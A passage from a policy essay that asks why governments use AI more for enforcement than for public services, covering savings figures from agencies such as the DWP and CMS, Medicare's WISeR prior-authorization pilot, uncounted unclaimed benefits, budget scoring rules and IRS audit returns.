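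Police forces have a worse problem. In an essay for the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Performance Measures for the Criminal Justice System* (1993), Wilson argued that they have no real measure of overall success, since crime depends on much besides policing. They rely on arrests, response times and the share of crimes they solve. In the same volume, the political scientist John DiIulio describes how FBI agents in J. Edgar Hoover's time padded their bank robbery statistics, and how drug agents in the 1970s kept making small street purchases and arrests instead of attempting harder investigations that might fail. A face recognition tool fits easily into a department that counts arrests. Wilson proposed measuring conditions street by street, for instance by paying a resident to count suspected drug dealers at set times. That would let departments test whether other kinds of software help, but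 it is much more work.

### Data

A model that produces risk scores usually learns from past cases, and tax and benefit offices have many of these in standard formats. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments imposed permanent surnames, land registers and uniform measures to make society "legible", meaning easy for officials to identify, count and tax. If he is right, enforcement AI may come first because centuries of record-keeping for tax also produced good training data.

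Other enforcement agencies have also built up useful records. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has a tool that learns from past company filings to flag new ones that may point to misconduct. The Environmental Protection Agency tested a model for choosing which sites to inspect under a waste law, and it improved detection of violations by 47%. Both examples appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for the federal body that also commissioned *Government by Algorithm*.

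The OECD suggests that AI is common in justice and law enforcement partly because these fields have comprehensive, structured data and a large volume of work. But it also lists strict rules on data access and sharing as a barrier in tax, so an office that has the data may not be free to use it.

I would expect this explanation to work better for tax and securities than for benefits.

The same records that show one person earns too much for a benefit can show that another earns little enough to qualify. A benefits office has no file of eligible people who never applied, because nobody audits them, but it could find many of them by comparing incomes with the eligibility rules. If states collected these records in order to tax, as Scott argued, then the data explanation partly rests on a preference for enforcement that is a few centuries old.

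Past enforcement records also become outdated. Karanicolas compares AI that relies on them to a general preparing for the last war, because rule-breakers change their methods.

### Who bears the error

Auditors can find overpayments in an agency's accounts, but a wrongly refused claim may go undetected unless the claimant appeals. The political scientists Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky made this criticism of audits of American welfare payments in 1983.

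The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, is a current example. It cost the federal government $102 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Grocery Dive. States run the programme, and the federal government calculates a payment error rate for each of them. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* explains that the rate for fiscal 2026 counts overpayments and underpayments of more than $58. If a state makes a procedural mistake, the whole benefit can count as an error even if the family was eligible. The rate doesn't count wrongful refusals of eligible families. It also leaves out refusals over paperwork, according to *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supports anti-poverty programmes.

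Under a 2025 law, most states with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of their residents' benefits from fiscal 2028. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, and states will owe nearly $11 billion if they don't bring it down, according to *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

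*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) works out how this affects a state's decisions. A state gains from enrolling a household if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the state's existing error rate. Suppose the state's rate is 10% and the household would get $300 a month. If the expected error is $15, or 5%, enrolling the household lowers the state's rate. If it is $45, or 15%, enrolling the household raises it. The law therefore rewards a state for turning away complicated cases, such as people whose working hours change every week, but not for turning everyone away. Software that predicts errors would make those complicated cases easier to pick out.

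CBPP (2026) reports that some states have tried to reduce payment errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get food stamps. But states can also reduce errors by requiring households to report fewer changes. Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) explains that reviewers count a change in a household's income as an error only if the household had to report it. Requiring people to report every small change therefore creates more errors.

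The law can reward a state for leaving errors alone. New Mexico's error rate is high enough for the state to postpone paying its share of the bill until 2030, and lowering the rate sooner could cost it money. According to the political reference site Ballotpedia, the state's income support director said that reducing errors was the top priority, but that the division was being strategic about when to do it.

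### Political credit

In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew described how members of Congress look for achievements they can plausibly claim as their own. Fighting fraud gives ministers a similar opportunity. When a news story about cheats makes people angry, a minister can promise a crackdown and announce an AI system. The minister gets credit at the launch, long before anyone knows whether the system works. The people it wrongly flags are scattered and mostly unknown to each other, so they are unlikely to spoil the announcement.

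The Republican chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees said the SNAP law would help "stop improper payments before they happen", according to Fox Business' *GOP's new landmark bill forces states to pay for costly food stamp errors*. Statements like this tend to blur fraud and error. The SNAP error rate also includes underpayments and honest mistakes, which speeches about waste leave out.

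Politicians can take credit for services too. The OECD suggests that public-facing AI is common partly because leaders want to show visible value. A new chatbot is easier to show to journalists than a letter telling a few thousand pensioners about unclaimed money. Political credit therefore explains a preference for visible projects better than a preference for enforcement.

### The target's weakness

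The political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in 1993 that officials tend to impose burdens on groups with little power and a poor public image, because those groups can't retaliate. Officials who don't dislike poor people may still do this if they notice which cases cause them trouble and avoid those cases.

Suppose an agency sends automated letters that each demand $400. Each letter costs $20 to produce and follow up, plus $600 if the recipient contests it. In a group where one recipient in 20 contests, the average cost is $50 and the agency clears $350 a letter. In a group where half contest, the average cost is $320 and it clears $80. The debts are the same size and the software is equally accurate in both groups, but the agency makes over four times as much per letter from the group that contests less. Wrong demands also look like successes if nobody contests them.

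People's lack of power can also affect the services they receive. When Arkansas and Idaho automated decisions about care for housebound patients, the software cut some patients' care drastically. Karanicolas recounts that complaints were ignored until legal aid and civil liberties lawyers sued.

This explanation and the one about measurable output lead to different predictions about rich taxpayers. An agency that only wants a large recovery figure would audit them whenever that brings in more money for the same effort, while an agency that avoids resistance would leave them alone even then.

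### Law

Enforcement agencies may also build more AI because the law requires less of them. They have some good reasons for secrecy. Anyone who knew which trades a market regulator's software flags could evade it or sell the information. Police forces often argue that disclosing their techniques helps criminals, and contractors claim trade secrets. Karanicolas notes that agencies could make their models harder to game by adding complexity or randomness, but this would also make them harder for outsiders to understand.

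The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has several exemptions for enforcement:

- It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for national security, defence or the military.
- It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, but governments can allow it for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.
- Developers must register "high-risk" systems, the Act's main regulated class, in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.
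- Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, but systems that the law authorises for detecting crime generally need not.
- In an emergency, police can start using a high-risk system first and ask for authorisation afterwards.

Tax offices may have the most freedom. The Act's introductory text says that tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement, and the high-risk list has no separate entry for tax, so a model that selects tax returns for audit probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

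But other parts of the Act are stricter on enforcement than on ordinary services. The high-risk list includes many police and border tools, but not normally a chatbot that explains the rules. The Act also bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. For benefits, the list covers both software that decides who qualifies and software that cuts or reclaims payments. Karanicolas finds that rules on AI rarely treat enforcement as a separate category. In the United States, narrow labels and withheld inventory entries may help enforcement agencies more than any formal exemption does.

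The EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses on the list, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The delay relaxes the rules more for police tools and benefit-fraud models than for simple chatbots, which had few duties to postpone.

### The case that service is simply harder

Defenders of government AI have a more innocent explanation, which is that enforcement is a narrower task than giving advice. Enforcement models rank cases and a human looks at the top of the list, so a poor ranking wastes some of the staff's time and some honest people's time. The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, by a member of staff at the Administrative Conference, says that such tools usually increase an agency's capacity without a matching increase in cost. People seeking advice ask about divorces,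 second jobs and dead relatives, often several at once, and the answer goes straight to them. A wrong answer can be in the newspapers by the evening, while a mistaken audit letter usually stays between the agency and the recipient.

This is a good argument, and it resembles the explanation about who bears the error, because in both, officials avoid the mistakes that other people will see. It applies best to advice. Most tax offices already had a virtual assistant by 2023, so the gap is more in what service tools can do than in how many there are.

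Newer language models have weakened the technical part of the argument. A scripted chatbot like the one on the IRS payment pages fails when a question isn't on its list. A language model can understand a question in the person's own words, ask for missing details and answer from the agency's published rules. It can still give a confident wrong answer, so the fear of public mistakes remains. That fear may now matter more than technical limits, since most of the largest US agencies already trust general chatbots enough to give them to thousands of staff.

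Better AI models also help enforcement, because they can process tips, contracts and case notes that older scoring models couldn't, and they need fewer past cases to learn from. Progress in AI could therefore improve services a great deal without closing the gap with enforcement.

Finding unclaimed benefits is a useful test of the technical argument because it needs very little open-ended advice. The office has to compare records and send a letter, which is about as hard as looking for overpayments. If technical difficulty alone explained why governments put enforcement first, tools for the two jobs would be about equally common.

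### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations give different answers about what would get the benefit office to build its second tool, and about what researchers should find elsewhere.

| Explanation | What would get the office to look for unclaimed benefits | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable output | Its funder starts to count and reward new claimants | AI goes to whichever task has a good measure, including services |
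| Data | Nothing more, since it already has the records | Enforcement and service tools appear together once records are good |
| Who bears the error | Auditors count wrong refusals as errors | Agencies invest less in catching overpayments, and more in avoiding wrong refusals, after such a change |
| Political credit | A minister wants to announce it | Launches follow scandals and precede elections, and tools survive poor results |
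| The target's weakness | People who miss out get lawyers or lobbyists | Among equally profitable targets, agencies choose those least able to contest, and shift when legal help improves |
| Law | Privacy rules let it use income records to contact people | Exempt agencies adopt a tool sooner than similar agencies without an exemption |
| Service is harder | Software can reliably handle the replies | The gap narrows as language models improve, even if incentives stay the same |

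To test the measurement explanation, researchers would need a consistent way to judge which results an agency can fairly claim as its own. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (Resh and Cho, 2019) does something close to this by sorting more than 20,000 objectives of US federal agencies by whether success depended on the agency's own work or on outside forces. Comparing a list like this with the AI inventories would be a reasonable first test.

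Secrecy makes the legal explanation especially hard to test. If exemptions encourage agencies to build enforcement tools, many of those tools will be missing from public registers, so counting registered tools could make the exemptions appear to have no effect. Researchers would have to look at contracts and court records instead.

Reforms also tend to change several things at once. The 2025 SNAP law made errors expensive for states and let its sponsors claim credit for fighting waste, so if states now rush to buy error-detection software, they could be trying to avoid the penalty or to win political credit. States that can postpone their payments offer a better comparison. Their politicians can claim as much credit as those elsewhere, but their budgets may suffer if errors fall too soon. If political credit is the main motive, these states should buy the software as early as the others,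 and if the penalty matters more, they should wait.

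## What official savings figures count

Ministers usually defend enforcement tools by citing a savings figure. The figure may be gross or net of the cost of the checks. It may be money an agency has recovered or an estimate of payments the agency would otherwise have made. It rarely includes the costs to the people being checked.

### Britain's £14.6 billion

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, has committed to £14.6 billion of gross savings by the end of 2030–31 from its work on fraud, error and debt. It repeated the figure in an October 2026 reply to an MP (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

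The savings total is gross, but deducting costs would probably reduce it by less than critics might expect. The department plans to add up to 3,000 counter-fraud staff. If it hired all 3,000 at £50,000 each a year, they would cost £900 million over six years, or about 6% of the total. The plan's other costs would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

Deciding what counts as a saving is harder. A review that stops an overpayment of £100 a week saves £1,000 if the mistake would have lasted another ten weeks, and £10,400 if it would have lasted two years. Somebody has to estimate how long it would have lasted, and nobody can check the estimate afterwards because the payments have stopped. The "debt" part has a similar weakness, since the department would have collected some of that money anyway. The whole £14.6 billion is a commitment, and most of the savings are still to come.

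It also isn't evidence of what AI saves. The MP, Ben Spencer, had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between groups of people. The department gave no numbers and said it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That wording would still allow a model to pick claims for ordinary review, with staff then referring the suspicious ones. The department has tested machine learning on live claims, but most of the measures it listed were extra staff, case reviews and new legal powers.

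The department also cited a fall in fraud as proof of strong controls, from a peak of 3.0% of benefit spending in 2021–22 to 2.2% now. Some of that fall would have happened without any new effort, because the peak came during the pandemic, when the department relaxed its checks to pay claims quickly. The fraud rate is still better evidence than the savings total, because staff estimate it by examining a random sample of claims.

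### Medicare's $22 for every $1

American agencies prefer to report a return ratio, the money recovered or saved for each dollar spent. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports that its Medicare work against fraud and improper payments returned $22.3 for every $1 in fiscal 2025, up from $14.6 in 2024 (CMS, 2026). Neither ratio covers Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

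CMS counts $41.9 billion of savings for 2025, and its ratio of savings to spending implies that it spent about $1.9 billion to get them. Only $6.3 billion of the savings were recoveries. Another $7.3 billion came from what CMS calls payment accuracy, and $28.4 billion came from "cost avoidance", which includes expelling providers from Medicare and denying claims automatically. Counting only recoveries, the return would be about $3.40 for every $1 spent.

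There is a good case for counting avoided costs, because money that reaches a fraudster rarely comes back. An agency that only chased payments after making them would look busy but lose more. But an avoided cost is an estimate of spending that didn't happen. A doctor may correct a denied claim and get the money a month later, and an expelled provider might never have billed as much as CMS assumes. The ratio also leaves out the time honest doctors spend fighting denials.

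The jump from 2024 is also odd, because savings rose by 59% while the implied spending rose by about 4%. CMS credits "bold actions" by the Trump administration. A few very large cases or a change in counting could also explain the jump, and the published totals don't show which explanation is right.

The health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), who investigates fraud against Medicare and Medicaid, reports its own ratio of $12.70 for every $1 in fiscal 2025. HHS-OIG's *About OIG Fact Sheet* labels this "expected recoveries", meaning money that offenders and overpaid firms are supposed to hand over, though some won't. The fact sheet also gives a much larger "total monetary impact" of $19.04 billion, as does HHS-OIG's *Saving Taxpayer Dollars in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Totals of this kind are mostly hypothetical. Of the $16.61 billion the office announced for the six months to March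 2025, $12.65 billion was "potential cost savings", according to RISE's *OIG report to Congress*. The ratio appears to leave out potential savings, which makes it the more conservative of the two numbers.

The states' Medicaid fraud units, which bring criminal and civil cases, have the lowest return of the three bodies. They recovered $4.64 for every dollar spent in fiscal 2025, almost $2 billion in all, according to HHS-OIG's *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report*. Across the three, the ratio rises as the definition of a saving gets looser. The bodies do different work, though, so the gap between $22.30 and $4.64 doesn't prove that CMS exaggerates.

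### A £5 million chatbot

Service tools also have savings figures, but much smaller ones. HMRC, the British tax authority, estimated that its digital assistant saved £5 million. If that figure covers the 5.48 million interactions it recorded in 2024, the assistant saved about 90p per interaction, presumably because staff had fewer calls and messages to answer.

That figure leaves out the taxpayers. Suppose each interaction spared somebody ten minutes on the phone, and value their time at £12 an hour. The public would then have gained about £11 million, twice what HMRC saved. (Wrong answers would reduce this, and nobody has put a price on those either.)

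A tool that finds unclaimed benefits would look even worse in a savings table. If it succeeded in finding 10,000 pensioners who were each missing £2,000 a year, the £20 million a year it added to public spending would appear in the accounts as a cost.

| Figure | Gross or net | Recovered or estimated | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, £14.6bn by 2030–31 | Gross | Estimated, mostly future | Cost of the work, burden on honest claimants |
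| CMS, $22.3 per $1 | Gross savings divided by cost | 15% recovered, the rest estimated | Doctors' time, harm from wrong denials |
| HHS-OIG, $12.70 per $1 | Gross recoveries divided by cost | Expected, not yet all received | Debts that nobody pays, cost of defending a case |
| Medicaid fraud units, $4.64 per $1 | Gross recoveries divided by cost | Recovered | Deterrence, cost of defending a case |
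| HMRC chatbot, £5m | Unclear | Estimated | Taxpayers' time, wrong answers |

Not every omission flatters the agency. Deterrence, the change in people's later behaviour, can be worth a lot, and the narrower ratios ignore it.

### How a saving turns into a loss

An invented example shows how much savings figures can leave out when they don't count false positives. A benefit office runs a model over 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are wrong. The model catches 1,600 (80%) of the wrong claims, but it also flags 4,900 (5%) of the 98,000 correct ones.

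Staff review all 6,500 flagged claims at £100 each, costing £650,000. They recover £2,000 from each wrong claim, £3.2 million in total. The agency is £2.55 million better off and can report a return of nearly £5 for every £1 spent.

Suppose each wrongly flagged person loses £600, perhaps through a frozen payment, a late rent charge and a couple of unpaid days off work. Together they lose £2.94 million, which turns the £2.55 million gain into a loss of £0.39 million. The model leaves the public better off only if the average loss is less than about £520 a person.

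If the office chose a stricter threshold instead, the model might catch only 60% of the wrong claims but flag just 2% of the correct ones.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 4,900 | 1,960 |
| Money recovered | £3.20m | £2.40m |
| Cost of reviews | £0.65m | £0.32m |
| Agency's net gain | £2.55m | £2.08m |
| Cost to people wrongly flagged | £2.94m | £1.18m |
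| Overall result | −£0.39m | +£0.91m |
| Return per £1 of reviews | £4.90 | £7.60 |

An office that wants the largest net saving would pick the loose threshold, which leaves the public worse off, while one that wants the best ratio would pick the strict threshold. A target for total savings, like the DWP's, can therefore lead to a worse choice than a target based on the ratio.

The calculation favours the agency by counting recovered overpayments in full. This money moves from claimants to the state, and many economists would not count all of it as a gain to society. But the calculation also understates the agency's benefits by leaving out deterrence. Agencies could measure the £600 by surveying people they had cleared. Until they do, we can only guess whether the overall result is a gain or a loss.

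### How WISeR pays for denials

In one American pilot, the estimated saving also sets a company's pay. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), Medicare's pilot of AI review, began in January 2026. It will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. About 6.4 million people in those states have traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly. The rules depend on where a patient is treated, so they can also apply to someone who travels in from another state, as Terzo (2026) explains in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*.

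Traditional Medicare had seldom asked doctors to get approval before treating someone. WISeR requires it for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. A doctor's staff upload the patient's records to the website of the company, or vendor, that handles their state, and software compares them with Medicare's coverage rules. If the records meet the rules, the software can approve the request at once, and the clinic receives a tracking number that lets it schedule the procedure and get paid. If they don't, a clinician decides. Doctors can resubmit a refused request or appeal.

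CMS pays each vendor a percentage of the spending that its reviews prevent, up to 20% according to Terzo. It reimburses the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* makes this comparison, citing GAO's description of how CMS calculates the vendors' pay.

CMS built in three safeguards:

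- A licensed clinician must make every decision not to pay.
- A vendor gets nothing for a denial that the patient wins on appeal.
- Vendors with poor scores for speed and accuracy earn less.

The third is weak because a low quality score cuts a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%. That figure comes from about 1,000 pages of CMS records on WISeR, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. A vendor with the worst score could make up a 10% cut by averting about 11% more spending.

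The appeal rule looks stronger, but it works only if people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare patients, nine in ten denials in 2024 went unappealed and four in five appeals succeeded, according to a headline from Terzo's outlet, 24/7 Wall St. If WISeR followed that pattern, vendors would lose their fee on about 8% of denials.

CMS calculates the fee after doctors have finished resubmitting, so a vendor gains nothing from refusing a request that it or a colleague later approves. It gains only when a request ends without a paid claim, and it earns the same whether the doctor drops a useless treatment or the patient gives up.

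### Approvals, denials and delays in 2026

CMS has been slow to publish results. In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) was still asking it for basic numbers, such as the percentage of requests approved in each state. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, leaks, hospitals and vendors.

In Texas, the vendor approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to figures from EFF's lawsuit reported by the online magazine Think Global Health. EFF compares this with an approval rate above 92% in Medicare Advantage. But Becker's' *Where prior authorization stands* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025. The vendor's 16% refusal rate is not dramatically higher, and CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. The 22% of requests approved only after human review matter more, because the vendor eventually judged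 that those patients needed the treatment, and the first stage delayed it.

Humata, the Oklahoma vendor, cites an 88% figure that has been reported in two ways. Its chief executive told Think Global Health that Humata immediately approves 88% of requests. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), the 88% applies only to cases in which the clinical data supports approval. If the second version is right, the software does not immediately approve about one in eight patients who qualify.

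Terzo reports that two vendors denied 5,944 requests in three months, while EFF reports that two vendors denied more than 20,000 in the first three months. Both draw on records that CMS released. Unless they describe different pairs of companies, one of the figures is wrong, and neither is a safe measure of scale. EFF also found that Virtix, the Washington State vendor, denied more requests than it approved, which is hard to reconcile with a programme aimed at a few bad doctors.

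The evidence on delays is stronger, because CMS's own letters document them. Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours. In February CMS told the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. It told the Arizona vendor, Zyter, that no decision letters had gone out. In another of the records, one request waited 83 days.

Hospitals in Washington State reported delays for patients. At the University of Washington's medical system, answers to prior authorization requests took 15 to 20 days on average, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Senator Maria Cantwell's office. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes WISeR, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses a procedure, so neither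 is a neutral source. The report's "before" times for approval, one day for urgent requests and three for others, also match CMS's official deadlines, so they may be targets rather than measurements. But the delays are consistent with what CMS was telling its vendors at the time.

Savings figures for WISeR will leave out some of the burdens and expenses it creates. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove a total of ten hours to get one back injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that approval for one patient came after the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive treatment. If Medicare paid the hospital, it lost money by "averting" the procedure. Denials also lead to more appeals, which the government pays other contractors to handle, and CMS says it has allowed for that.

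It is unclear how much of this is AI's fault. Doctors suspect that software garbled some of their records. One documented four times that a patient had no numbness, then received a denial that cited numbness. Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any such errors. The Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Outsiders don't seem to know for certain who or what makes the decisions. An engineer at one vendor told Think Global Health that the AI does much the same as the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and claimed that CMS staff make the final decisions. But GAO concluded in May that the arrangement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims.

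### The government's defence

The government bases its case for WISeR on real waste. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and the health department's inspector general raised "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse". Advisers to Congress had flagged one of the spinal procedures as overused. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, says the aim is to protect patients from care that "some unscrupulous doctor" wants to perform on them. Unnecessary spinal surgery harms people, so a correct denial can benefit the patient.

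From July 2026, starting in Washington State, CMS will also let providers skip the reviews if they win approval for 90% of at least ten requests (National Law Review, *Willy Wonka and WISeR*, 2026). Only 62% of Texan requests were approved at the first attempt, so many providers may struggle to qualify. Hanson points out that the warning letters show regulators doing their job. They don't establish that anyone lost treatment they needed.

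The best evidence that WISeR has an effect comes from a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, which Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. They used electronic health records to compare the number of procedures in the six pilot states with the number elsewhere. The figures below show the change in the first half of 2026.

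| Service | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row serves as a check. If something else had reduced medical care in the pilot states, use of the services in that row should have fallen sharply too, but the change was not statistically significant. So WISeR almost certainly reduced the procedures it targeted. The records include patients outside Medicare, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

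But the effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned how to write a successful request, or some of the early fall may have been procedures that were only delayed. The study also can't answer the main question, which is whether the missing procedures were the useless ones. A fall in procedures isn't enough to show that, because a queue would reduce them too.

On the day the WISeR pilot began, CMS separately cut what Medicare pays for skin substitutes, which it expects to save nearly $20 billion a year without making patients wait. An official estimate that simply compares spending before and after January 2026 would credit WISeR's vendors with savings that came from the lower price.

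WISeR may expand, as a 2025 CMS planning document discusses adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. It may also be shut down. The House Appropriations Committee has voted twice to cut off its funding, but neither ban became law, and in July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The current stopgap funding expires on 11 December.

### Errors that governments must count

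The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires US federal agencies to estimate improper payments every year in each programme at serious risk of them, publish the results and explain how they will respond. The estimates for fiscal 2024 totalled about $162 billion, mostly overpayments, according to GAO. The SNAP error rate is a similar statistic. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, cites a rate of 36% for the pandemic's emergency unemployment aid and argues that even this understated the losses.

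The total includes underpayments and payments with missing paperwork, but not eligible people who received nothing. No general federal law requires agencies to estimate how many eligible people go without benefits across their programmes, though some publish figures. The IRS has long estimated that about one in five workers who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people on low wages, don't claim it.

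Britain has the same imbalance in a milder form. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error every year, and for 2024–25 it put overpayments at about £9.5 billion and underpayments at about £1.2 billion. The underpayment figure covers only people who already had a claim. The department estimates take-up, the share of entitled people who claim, only for certain pensioner benefits. In 2022–23 about a third of the households entitled to Pension Credit, which tops up low incomes in old age, weren't getting it. There is no official take-up estimate for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age.

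Private estimates fill the gap, with large margins of error. Policy in Practice, a consultancy, put unclaimed support in Britain at about £23 billion a year in 2024. It sells software that finds unclaimed benefits, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Its total also includes help with council tax and household bills as well as DWP benefits. Even half that amount would exceed the department's overpayments.

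The imbalance exists partly because people who never claimed have no files to sample. Researchers must instead survey households, work out what each one is entitled to, and rely on people to report their incomes correctly. This difficulty justifies less precise figures but not a complete lack of them, especially now that the DWP receives most people's earnings every month from the tax system.

### Savings that Congress does not credit

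American budget rules discourage lawmakers from paying for more enforcement, even when it produces high returns. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what each bill will cost, a process called scoring, and follows a shared set of scorekeeping guidelines. Under guidelines 3 and 14, a bill that gives an agency more money for enforcement generally gets no credit for the extra revenue or savings, so it is scored only as a cost.

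Cuts are scored differently, as CBO's *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues* explains. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $79.6 billion in multi-year funding. CBO estimated in early 2024 that taking back $20 billion of it would reduce revenue by $44 billion and so add $24 billion to the deficit. The score of a bill making that cut would include the lost revenue, but a bill giving the IRS another $20 billion would be scored only as $20 billion of spending. An agency can therefore use a measured return more effectively to defend existing funding than to win new funding.

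The return itself is solid by the standards of this field. CBO uses a benchmark of about $6.40 in revenue for each extra dollar of IRS enforcement, and it adjusts for things that agencies' own ratios tend to skip:

- Returns shrink as spending grows, because the IRS pursues the best cases first. Each 10% increase in spending above a base level lowers the return by 10%, so the first such increase takes $6.40 to about $5.80.
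- Taxpayers learn to avoid new checks, which costs another 3% a year after 2026.
- New auditors produce about a quarter of the full return in their first year and three quarters in their second.
- People who have gone through a field audit later pay more tax voluntarily, by about 20% of what the audit collected.

CBO also assumes that the return on enforcement rises by 5% for every 8% increase in spending on taxpayer services and computer systems. In the earlier Holmstrom and Milgrom example, checking and helping competed for the same staff. On CBO's assumption, a tax office that underfunded its help desk would also weaken its audits.

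The scorekeeping rule is limited evidence against the idea that money flows to whatever shows a return. Congress provided the $79.6 billion, including $45.6 billion for enforcement and $3.2 billion for taxpayer services, even though the rule denied it credit for the revenue. The protection for existing money then failed as well. Congress began taking the funds back within a year, and by 2026 the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its staff, including auditors whose work had a measured return.

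The rule does not favor services either. It gives a bill no credit for gains but may still count its costs, so a bill to find people with unclaimed benefits could presumably be charged for the benefits they then received.

Some enforcement bodies avoid the problem because they don't have to argue for their funding each year. About 80% of the health department inspector general's budget comes from a fraud-control programme that Congress wrote into law. WISeR avoids it by paying vendors out of avoided spending, so Congress doesn't first have to vote extra money for reviewers. That may be part of the appeal for an agency that wants more checks. A help desk can't be funded this way because it has no denied claims to take a share of.

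## Controlled studies of audits, fraud models and service tools

Official savings figures rarely come from comparing the people an agency checked with similar people it did not check. Researchers have made that comparison for tax audits, for some models that choose whom to check, and for a few tools that help the public or the officials who serve them. Many of the AI studies are simulations on old records, which are weaker evidence than trials of working systems but stronger than official savings figures.

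### What an extra audit brings in

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, studied about 710,000 in-person IRS audits of individuals' tax returns for 2010 to 2014. They estimated the cost of the audits from IRS logs of staff hours on each case and from the agency's accounts for everything else, such as managers, training, rent and computers. Auditors' time on the cases was about a fifth of the full cost. The average audit cost $6,418 and brought in $13,930, or $2.17 for every dollar spent.

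Audits of richer people were much more profitable. Auditing someone in the bottom half of the income distribution took about 28 hours and lost a little money. Auditing someone in the top 0.1% took about 65 hours and cost nearly three times as much, but brought in about $95,000.

These averages don't show what would happen if the IRS did more audits, because the agency might already have picked the best cases. Boning and colleagues tested this using a budget squeeze, during which the share of returns audited fell from 0.92% for 2010 to 0.56% for 2014. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first, the remaining ones would have brought in more relative to auditors' wages. But the ratio barely changed, from 11.0 for 2010 to 11.2 for 2014, so the lost audits were probably about as productive as the remaining ones. A fall in cheating over the same years is unlikely to have hidden an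 improvement in selection, because revenue from the IRS's random research audits rose slightly.

Extra audits also cost less than average ones, because about 27% of the cost is central overhead that wouldn't grow. For people between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the average return is $2.18 per dollar spent. Dividing that by 0.73 gives a return of $2.99 per dollar for an extra audit.

The random audits also let researchers measure deterrence. Taxpayers the IRS picks because they look suspicious differ from everyone else, so comparing the two groups' later tax payments would be misleading. Boning and colleagues paired each randomly audited taxpayer with an unaudited one of the same type, from the same year and with nearly the same income. The two groups paid similar tax before the audits. Afterwards, the audited group paid roughly $300 a year more, and the gap lasted for the 14 years of data.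 Discounted at 3% a year, the extra tax comes to $3,258, or 3.2 times the $1,026 that the average random audit collected directly. Including it multiplies the return by 4.2, from $2.99 to more than $12.

The table shows revenue for each dollar the IRS spends.

| Taxpayer's income | Average audit | Extra audit | Extra audit, with later tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | About $5 |
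| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | $2.99 | Over $12 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | About $3.20 | $4.35 | Too uncertain |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.63 | Too uncertain |

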